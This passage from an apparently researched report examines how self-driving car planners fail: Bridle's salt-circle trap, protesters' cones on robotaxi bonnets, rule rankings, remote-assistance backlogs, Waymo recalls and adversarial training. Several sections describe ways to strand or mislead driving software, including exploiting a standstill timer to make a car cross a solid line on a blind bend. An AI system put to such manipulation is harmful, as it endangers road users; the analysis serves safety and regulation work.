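Developers who repair a planner need to know whether they have fixed the cause of a failure or only the one case they tested. If they reduce Apollo's buffer to 0.29 metres, the 2.7-metre lane has 2.12 metres left and passes the test, but a lane narrowed to 2.6 metres by roadworks has only 2.02 and still counts as blocked. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns one failure into a family of tests. The system extracts the pattern behind the failure, and a language model proposes variations in the route, weather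 and other road users. Fixed rules then build the new scenes, and the researchers check whether the original cause is still present. Their example is a collision, but the approach would also suit needless stops.

Companies may find such tools hard to adopt. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driving systems, reports what practitioners thought of AutoFuzz, a fuzzer that searches simulated scenes for traffic violations. They found it promising, but said that many of their test scenes are recordings of real drives, which they can't freely change. Engineers can use a recording to check that the planner handled the boxes where they stood, but not to find out what it would do if the boxes were 10 centimetres closer to the lane.

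The planners in commercial robotaxis are not public, so outside researchers can't run PlanFuzz on them. Baidu, which develops Apollo, also operates robotaxis, but they may not use the same 0.4-metre buffer. The Waymo car that stopped beside cones that weren't blocking its way suggests that commercial planners can also be too cautious, though the cause of that stop remains disputed. A planner that is largely a trained network may have no buffer written in its code. Wan and colleagues expect that PlanFuzz could still work on such a planner by calculating how small changes in the scene affect the network's output, but they have not tested this.

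## Rules that permit entry but not exit, and what the car does when no move is allowed

In March 2017, the artist James Bridle poured a solid circle of salt a few metres wide onto the ground on Mount Parnassus in Greece, then drew a broken circle around it. Where a road has a solid and a broken line side by side, drivers on the broken side may cross and drivers on the solid side may not. A self-driving car that obeyed these markings could enter the circle but not leave. Bridle (2017) describes the work, *Autonomous Trap 001*, as ground markings "to trap autonomous vehicles". The car has enough room to drive out and is held only by the rules, whereas a planner with an oversized safety buffer stops because it measures too little room.

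### One way in and no way out

A car outside the trap meets the broken line first, so it may drive in or stay where it is. Once inside, it meets the solid line first and has to stay, because the rules don't let it cross a solid line from that side.

Every move into the circle is legal, so a planner that checks one manoeuvre at a time won't detect a problem until the car is inside. A planner that looks further ahead could check, before crossing the broken line, whether any permitted route leads back out. It would find none and stay out. This helps if the car can drive round the circle, but if the circle covers the whole width of the road, the car gets stuck in front of it. Looking ahead also doesn't help if someone draws the lines around a parked car.

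The same situation can arise by accident. Suppose a car turns into a one-way street where roadworks have closed the far end. It can't go forward, and the law forbids it to drive back the way it came. A human driver would probably reverse out carefully, perhaps with a road worker waving them back.

### What Bridle tested

Bridle did not have a self-driving car to trap. In an extract from a 2022 book, Macmillan's *Thinking Otherwise*, Bridle describes the vehicle as a rented SEAT hatchback with a few cheap webcams and a smartphone taped to the steering wheel. While Bridle drove, a neural network learned to match the camera views to the steering and speed. After a couple of weeks, the software could keep a vehicle on the road in a simulator, but the real car "never – quite – drove itself".

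Bridle said the same at the time. In We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding*, Bridle says the car in the video is not autonomous, and in Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*, Bridle calls it a "research vehicle". Science Gallery London's *Autonomous Trap 001*, however, credits Bridle with building a self-driving car and describes the car in the circle as trapped. Bridle's own accounts don't support that description, and nobody appears to have tried the circle on a driverless car, so it is best treated as a thought experiment.

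The trap might well fail. Bridle argued that any machine trained to obey the rules of the road should obey the rule against crossing solid lines, but left open whether carmakers' training data include that rule. A network that only imitates human steering, like Bridle's, has no written rule about solid lines. It has learned from drivers who rarely cross them, which may or may not be enough to stop it. A car with explicit lane rules would be more likely to stay inside the ring, but its perception system would first have to classify a ring of salt as lane paint, even though ordinary lane lines don't curve that tightly.

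### Rules that the planner may break

The circle traps a car only if the car treats its rules as absolute. The car's planner then excludes any path that would break a rule. If every path out of the circle would break one, the car stands still.

Traffic rules usually have exceptions. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to cross a double white line if the line nearest to them is solid. But if the road is clear, they may cross when necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. A car programmed with only the ban would wait behind a broken-down lorry until the lorry moved, even when it could legally pass.

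Programmers can add the exceptions, but the car then has to recognise when each one applies. A broken-down lorry and a lorry queuing at a red light are both stationary, but pulling out to pass the second could be dangerous. Programmers also can't list exceptions for situations they haven't thought of.

An alternative is to rank the rules, so that the car can break a less important one to satisfy a more important one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed such a system at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule assigns a number to every possible outcome, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it. The number is zero if the outcome complies fully, and larger the worse the violation. For a speed limit, the number could be how long the car exceeds the limit, so that a car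 with a good reason to speed would still do so as briefly as possible.

A rulebook ranks a set of such rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than x does. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves down the list only if they tie.

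Rulebooks don't treat any outcome as impossible or forbidden. Even if every option is bad, the planner can always pick the least bad one. The car may still not move, because the least bad option may be to stay put.

### Passing a parked vehicle

In an example from Censi and colleagues, a stopped vehicle obstructs the car's lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to pass with more clearance. The rules cover being blocked, staying in the lane, keeping a minimum distance from obstacles and taking a short path.

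Censi and colleagues put the rule against being blocked at the top, so stopping is the worst choice. The next rule determines how the car passes. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the lane boundary, and if lane keeping ranks higher, it squeezes past within the lane. They ran both rankings through the planning software of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, and the software planned the expected path in each case, though this doesn't show which ranking is safer in traffic.

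In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They also argued that regulators should set the most important priorities, such as those on safety and liability, after public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers.

### The salt circle under two rankings

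The same method can be applied to Bridle's circle. Suppose the surroundings are empty, so neither staying nor leaving risks a collision, and only two rules matter:

| Option | Forbidden line crossings | Stuck (1 = yes, 0 = no) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the circle | 0 | 1 |
| Drive out | 1 | 0 |

If obeying markings ranks above making progress, the planner first compares how many markings each option crosses. Staying crosses none and leaving crosses one, so the planner selects staying without comparing progress. Waiting doesn't change either count, so the car stays in the circle permanently.

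If making progress ranks above obeying road markings, the car drives out of the circle immediately. But the same ranking would make it cross solid lines on ordinary roads whenever it was held up, even for a few seconds at the back of a queue. A designer could add a delay, so that markings rank above progress for the first 60 seconds at a standstill and below it after that. The car would then wait in the circle for a minute and leave.

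The delay frees the car, but it also lets anyone who can block the car for a minute make it cross a line at a place and time they choose. For example, someone could park across its lane on a bend, where the centre line is solid because drivers can't see far enough to overtake. After 60 seconds, the car would pull out into the oncoming lane. A rule against collisions would still rank above every other rule, but it can only account for vehicles the sensors have detected, and on a bend they may not detect an oncoming car until very late. A longer delay would make this trick slower, but the car would also wait longer whenever something blocked it by accident.

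Censi and colleagues also allow rules of equal rank to be added together with weights. A designer could count one forbidden crossing as equal to 60 seconds of delay, giving

cost = 60 × forbidden crossings + expected delay in seconds

The car would then cross the line as soon as it predicted a wait of more than a minute. It could leave the circle at once, because the salt won't move, and still wait behind a lorry at a red light that will change in 20 seconds. The delay can be hard to predict, though. A delivery van with its hazard lights on might leave in half a minute or in half an hour, and even an experienced driver can only guess which.

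### Stopping safely and asking for help

When a driverless car has no acceptable path, its designers usually have it stop and get help. This stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, works well for a car with a failing sensor, because stopping removes most of the danger. It doesn't help the car in the salt circle, which is already stationary and in no danger. The minimal risk condition addresses the risk of a crash, but not how the car will get moving again. The car may not even be able to pull over first, because the rules or obstacles that block its route may also block its way to the kerb.

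Remote assistance adds the missing move from inside to outside to the two-state model, allowed if a person approves it. Waymo's remote staff, called "fleet response" agents, answer questions from the driving software when it meets an unusual situation, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An agent who saw the salt circle through the car's cameras would presumably recognise it as a prank and let the car drive out. This avoids both the permanent stop and the exploitable timer, but it requires a working connection, an available agent and a correct answer.

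Remote agents can give wrong advice, as may have happened in 2021 when a Waymo car got stuck beside cones in Chandler, Arizona. An agent has to judge an unfamiliar street from camera images, often quickly, and may misunderstand what the cones are for, just as the software did. The more authority the agent has over the car, the more harm a wrong answer can do. A sensible compromise is for the agent to settle questions such as which lane is open, while the car continues to avoid people and obstacles by itself.

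### A cone on the bonnet

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and remote staff could not get the cars moving again. The protesters were from Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars. They opposed plans to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours, which the state approved despite the protest. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group's "Week of Cone" video told people to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and put the cone gently on the bonnet.

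KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one of these protests, in which two people ran up to a driverless car and set a cone on its bonnet. The car's side lights began to flash orange and it stayed where it was. A car stopped this way normally stayed there until someone came to remove the cone. The group had stopped cars with cones dozens of times over a few months.

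It is well documented that a cone can disable these cars, but the reason is unclear, and neither company answered questions about it. Ziwen Wan, who led the research on needless stops, told the reporters that overcautious software partly explains why driverless cars halt abruptly. That may be part of the answer, but his findings came from open-source software and concerned objects beside the road.

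The cone may have blocked a sensor's view, and the car stopped because it could no longer monitor the road ahead. Or perception may have correctly reported a traffic cone directly in front of the car. Because the cone moves with the car, the planner would never find a clear path, whichever way it steered. The companies may also have programmed their cars to stop when somebody interferes with them. These explanations are conjecture, and neither company seems to have published the car records that would probably settle the question. Those records should show a blocked sensor, a cone in the list of objects or a tampering alert.

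Stopping was also not obviously a mistake. A human driver with a cone on the bonnet would stop too, since it could slide off into traffic or hide a pedestrian. But the driver could then get out and remove it. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to do that, and a remote agent can't do it either, so someone has to go to the car, which takes far longer than putting the cone there. Cruise told Taylor that the protests had little impact on its fleet, but added that deliberately obstructing its cars could cause congestion. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit later that year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company eventually ceased operations.

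### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve round them.

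A car at a dark traffic light still has a legal move. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dead signals as a four-way stop, as human drivers are taught to do. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it should proceed. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small. During the power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests suddenly came in at once that a backlog formed.

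Waymo (2026) gives the fullest account, in a later filing to California's utilities commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

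The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the number caused by dark signals. The count is also a poor measure of the harm done, since two minutes in the middle of a junction can matter much more than ten minutes at the kerb.

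The cars were in much the same position as the car in the salt circle. Their programming let them leave only with a person's approval, and according to the filing, they wait until an agent responds. If they had proceeded after a minute without an answer, the backlog would have mattered less, but some cars would have entered crowded junctions before their software had determined that it was safe.

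### How many people it takes

A company can employ far fewer remote agents than it has cars because cars rarely need help at the same moment. At a city hearing, Waymo revealed that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, so each agent covered about 36. The number of agents needed at any moment is roughly

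agents needed = requests per minute × minutes per request

As an invented example, suppose 70 agents serve 2,500 cars, each car makes one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. The agents can handle 70 requests a minute and receive about 42. Then the power fails, and 800 of the cars begin to make a request every ten minutes. Those cars now send 80 requests a minute and the others send 28, for a total of 108, so the queue initially grows by 38 cars a minute.

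The published figures don't fully explain the backlog. Spread evenly over 11 hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute, so about 11 agents could have kept up even if every crossing had required a one-minute check. The requests must have been tightly bunched, taken much longer than a minute each, or come largely from other problems such as the congestion. The filing gives neither the number of requests nor how long agents took to answer them.

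CBS News instead reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Most of them pulled over and parked, but there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. Both could have happened, but more agents would help only with the volume of requests. A car with no connection can't reach an agent and has to rely on its own rules. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, argues that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service and that regulators were wrong to require a connection.

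City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its line for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*. The filing says Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand.

Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. His concern seems justified, because an earthquake could cut power, damage the mobile network and block streets all at once, so cars would need help more often and have fewer ways to get it.

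### Changes since the power cut

Waymo says it has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as having a power cut. Cars in a marked region have more reason to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they ask for confirmation less often. This is better than a timer because the cars act on evidence about the cause of the problem. It still requires someone to mark the right area and the information to reach the cars, and it covers only the kind of failure that has already happened.

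Another mass blockage followed within seven months. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and had to be towed. The incident shows that an electric car can't wait indefinitely for a situation to clear, and that a remote agent can't help a car with an empty battery. It doesn't prove that the December repairs failed, because the congestion would have delayed human drivers as well.

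California's motor vehicle department adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026, as it announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Several of them deal with stranded cars:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can use geofencing to keep driverless cars out of certain areas during an emergency, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*.
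- Each company's plan for first responders must explain how to remove a vehicle from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).
- Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for licensing and training, and companies must report more about immobilised vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The department can also limit a company's fleet size or where it operates if public safety requires it.

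The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The 30-second requirement addresses the 53-minute wait. Training should reduce wrong advice of the kind reported in Chandler, but it won't shorten the queue when hundreds of cars need help at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, has called for federal rules that would guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. In its January filing, Waymo opposed any required response time for a related service, passenger support, arguing that staffing needs will change as the fleet grows and the cars learn to handle more situations by themselves.

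Texas is also introducing licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders there (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California has since gone further and will fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). That gives companies a reason to keep enough recovery staff near their cars. But half an hour is a very long time for a fire engine to wait, and the fine will do little about shorter blockages unless the cars can get out of the way by themselves.

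## Closed lanes, police signals and school buses

Robotaxis have also made the opposite mistake, driving on when they should have stopped or stayed out. Nobody set up the scenes below to mislead a car. In most of them, something temporary had changed what the road permitted: cones closed a lane that was normally open, a police officer's signals overrode the usual right of way, or a school bus put out its stop arm.

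The most detailed records are the recall reports that manufacturers file with the safety regulator NHTSA. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that doesn't require a trip to a garage. Because manufacturers write the reports themselves, the causes given below are mostly Waymo's own account.

### Driving between the cones

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes under construction on 18 May.

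Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure. It is unclear from the filing how much each cause contributed in the Bay Area cases. A car that wrongly prioritised other hazards could detect every cone correctly and still drive between them.

An invented example shows how the two causes can combine. Suppose a planner gives staying behind a dangerously slow lorry a penalty of 20 and driving in a closed lane a penalty of 50. The perception system estimates a 30% chance that the next lane is closed, so moving into it has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 50 = 15. This is less than 20, so the planner changes lanes. Better recognition would prevent this, because at a 50% chance the expected penalty is 25. A higher penalty for closed lanes would also work, since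 0.3 × 80 is 24. Waymo's planner may calculate this differently, but its update changed both recognition and priority. If the penalty were too high, the car might fail to avoid a crash ahead by moving into an open lane with a few stray cones beside it.

The update also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which should limit the harm if it recognises the zone late. Waymo told NHTSA that it had also improved its handling of planned closures and given remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that enters one. The advance information seems especially useful for cases like Phoenix, where a list of planned roadworks could have kept the cars out even though they missed the signs. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

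Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars in May, said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die. He said the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

### Closed lanes again in the autumn

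The problem continued after the June update. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, and each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 incidents, but 11 is too few to show that the risk is low. If each entry carried the same independent risk of a collision, 11 entries without one would still be compatible with a risk of almost one in four. The recall counts also leave out the closures that the cars handled correctly, so they can't be used to work out how often the cars fail.

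California's motor vehicle department had already barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The department said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections in response to the incidents in May.

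The department cited two incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If these dates and the recall counts are right, the three incidents of 9 November were separate from the Burlingame entries four days earlier.

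The highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

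A traffic break has no cones or signs, so a driver has to infer the rule from how the police are driving. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind. Waymo's June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Police can hold back traffic on any stretch of road, so the improvement may not have applied here.

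Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). It still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. At the end of November, it had no software fix for the closed-lane recall, so it kept its driverless cars off freeways. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

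### An officer hidden by traffic

The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises from Waymo's filing. A crash report that Waymo submitted in May, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same collision, although the public version leaves out the day. Taken together, the two accounts give this sequence:

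1. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached an intersection in Austin, Texas, where police officers were directing traffic.
2. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped.
3. Cross traffic passed between the car and the officer, and briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors.
4. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward.
5. Another car, which an officer had directed into the intersection, came out from behind a large obstruction.
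6. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the other car struck its front right side.

The crash report lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries, though both cars had to be towed. It doesn't mention the hidden officer. That explanation comes from the later recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the officer was temporarily obstructed after the car had followed directions.

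The car had obeyed the officer at step 2, so its software could evidently detect an officer and respond to the gesture. Once the software could no longer observe the order, it wrongly acted as if the order no longer applied.

Some cars keep a stop sign in memory until they have passed it, but that wouldn't be enough for an officer's order. A sign stays in place and applies to every driver who reaches it, while an officer's order may apply to only one lane and ends when the officer or a colleague changes it, or when the police hand control back to the traffic lights. The software would need to store what the order was, who gave it, which traffic it covered and what would end it.

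It would also need to distinguish an officer who is out of sight from one who has left. Suppose the software puts the chance that the officer is still directing traffic at 95%. If a lorry blocks the view, failing to see the officer says nothing about whether the officer is there, and the chance should stay at 95%. Now suppose the view is clear and the software would detect an officer who was there 98% of the time. If it detects nobody, the chance drops to

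(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 28%

A second clear and independent look that finds nobody would bring the chance that someone is there below 1%. So the software has to keep track of which areas it can see as well as what it has detected there. In Austin, a clear view of the intersection was not enough because the person giving the order was outside that view.

A car that remembers an order, however, may wait for a signal that nobody will give if the officer leaves while a lorry blocks its view. A time limit would get it moving again, but would repeat the Austin error whenever an officer held traffic for longer than the limit. It would be safer for the car to follow the order until it had a clear view of where the officer stood, and to ask remote staff if it still couldn't tell whether the order had ended.

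The car also has to decide whose signals to obey. Hogan asks what it should do if someone directing traffic who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. Clothing isn't a reliable guide, because a flagger at roadworks has authority without a police uniform and a prankster can buy a reflective jacket. If the car remembers instructions, one false "stop" could hold it long after the prankster has walked away.

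Waymo began sending out an update for manual traffic control in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision. It says the update improves how the cars respond to such commands, which could mean that they now store an order or only that they are slower to move off.

### Moving off beside a school bus

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that might stop for a bus and then move off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the problem unusually clearly.

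Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Software first released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

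The existing rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until new prediction software began to give it different predictions. Tests of the prediction software alone might well have missed the error, which arose from how the planner used the predictions. As with the construction zones, the fault lay partly in how the software ranked two sensible aims. The update stops the car from putting traffic flow ahead of staying still for a school bus.

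Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it announced the recall. It reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. But the school district in Austin had counted 20 citations by 1 December, including at least one after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Schools in Atlanta knew of six more cases. The fault Waymo identified may therefore fully explain only some of the incidents.

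In one Austin case, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating anywhere within district boundaries during the hours when students were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News.

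The incidents continued into 2026. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus loading students, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. This is strong evidence that the update did not solve the whole problem. It doesn't necessarily mean the update made things worse, since Waymo's fleet and mileage were growing and the period after the update was much longer than the one before. NHTSA also wants to find out what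 caused the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone must record and report a violation before a citation is issued, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Better evidence would be a count of all the stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally.

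### Flooded roads, gates and chains

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because on faster roads they might slow down for deep water but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the case behind the recall. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but drove on at reduced speed.

As an interim measure, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood. NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and told it to amend its report. The same month, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests the first restrictions were not tight enough.

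An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles whose older software had led to collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that NHTSA had already identified and nine that Waymo reported during the investigation. None caused an injury. Waymo attributed them to either how the car detected the barrier or how it responded. Detection is a plausible cause because a thin chain across a driveway returns few laser pulses and covers few camera pixels.

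Waymo had installed the improved software across its fleet by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it decided on the recall. It says the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but the report gives no figures showing by how much.

### Accidents that reveal a weakness

The recall reports attribute the errors to Waymo's own software, and none describes tampering with the cars or the scenes. Road crews put out the cones to protect workers, the officers were controlling traffic, and the buses were picking up or dropping off children, so none of these cases is evidence of an attack.

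Waymo's cars combine cameras, LiDAR and radar with detailed maps, yet some still misclassified closed lanes as open or prioritized another goal over avoiding them. These failures show that robotaxis on public roads have weaknesses similar to those found in research systems. Since ordinary roadworks could cause such failures, an attacker might not need a specially computed pattern to do the same.

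The errors also came in clusters, as one would expect from cars that share software. Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Human drivers also sometimes repeat a mistake they see ahead of them. In April 2024 a Waymo car pulled over in a coned-off area by a freeway ramp in San Francisco, and other cars, some driven by people, followed it in, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Six Waymo cars got stuck. The first could not reroute because its only alternative was the freeway, where Waymo did not yet allow its cars without a human driver.

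Repeated mistakes would help an attacker, who needs a scene that works reliably. But the recall reports don't give an attacker's chance of success, or describe the exact position of the cones, the surrounding traffic or the hazards that the cars were trying to avoid. Waymo may also have changed the software by the time anyone rebuilt the scene. The Austin collision also depended on passing traffic hiding the officer at the wrong moment, which would be hard to arrange.

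### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo usually answers criticism by saying that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. In November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. A year earlier it had claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In June it put the reduction at 13-fold, or about 92%, and its total distance at more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

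Waymo produced these figures itself and has an interest in the result, but NPR cites analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the company's claim to be safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) used federal data to calculate that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

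A comparison of crashes leaves out dangerous acts that don't cause a crash, such as the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, or a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone. It also leaves out the hours that other drivers lose behind a stranded robotaxi. It does include cases such as the January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a Santa Monica school. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, and the child reported minor injuries. Both federal agencies are investigating.

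An average can also hide poor performance in rare situations. As an invented example, suppose a robotaxi has 95% fewer crashes than a human driver on 999 miles out of every 1,000, but 20 times as many on the remaining mile, which runs through roadworks. If a human driver is equally likely to crash on any of these miles, the robotaxi's overall rate is

0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.07

of the human rate. It would still have 93% fewer crashes overall, so the headline figure would barely reveal the problem. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has suspended them twice since, so most of the miles behind its totals probably come from ordinary streets. The workers in a closed freeway lane need a figure for closed freeway lanes.

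Comparing robotaxi companies is harder still. Waymo has had more recalls over closures and school buses than a small operator would be expected to have, because its far larger fleet encounters more of them. The Los Angeles Times notes that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim to be safer than human drivers, and that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driverless Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. NHTSA's separate case about Tesla's cameras in fog and glare involves cars with a driver who was supposed to intervene, so its nine incidents aren't comparable with Waymo's. A fair ranking would need each company's errors per closure, officer or school bus encountered, counted in the same way.

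## Training, guarantees and consistency checks against manipulated scenes

A manufacturer can repair a failure it knows about, such as cars moving off beside a school bus, but an attacker can look for a scene the repair doesn't cover. Defences against manipulation therefore try to cover a whole class of changes to a scene. Much of the research concerns patches, which are patterns confined to one part of the picture, such as a sticker on a sign. *IPG* (2025), a paper on training against patches, calls comprehensive defence against them "an elusive goal".

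### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training adjusts a network to make few errors on the worst altered version of each picture in its collection, instead of on the pictures as they are. The designer chooses a set S of permitted changes, such as moving every pixel by at most a small amount e. Training then looks for the network settings θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

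where x is a picture, y its correct label and δ a change, and the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. No computer can try every change in S, so at each training step an attack searches for a bad one and the network learns from the result. If the attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually drops too. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because the network has to give up patterns that predict the label well but break easily.

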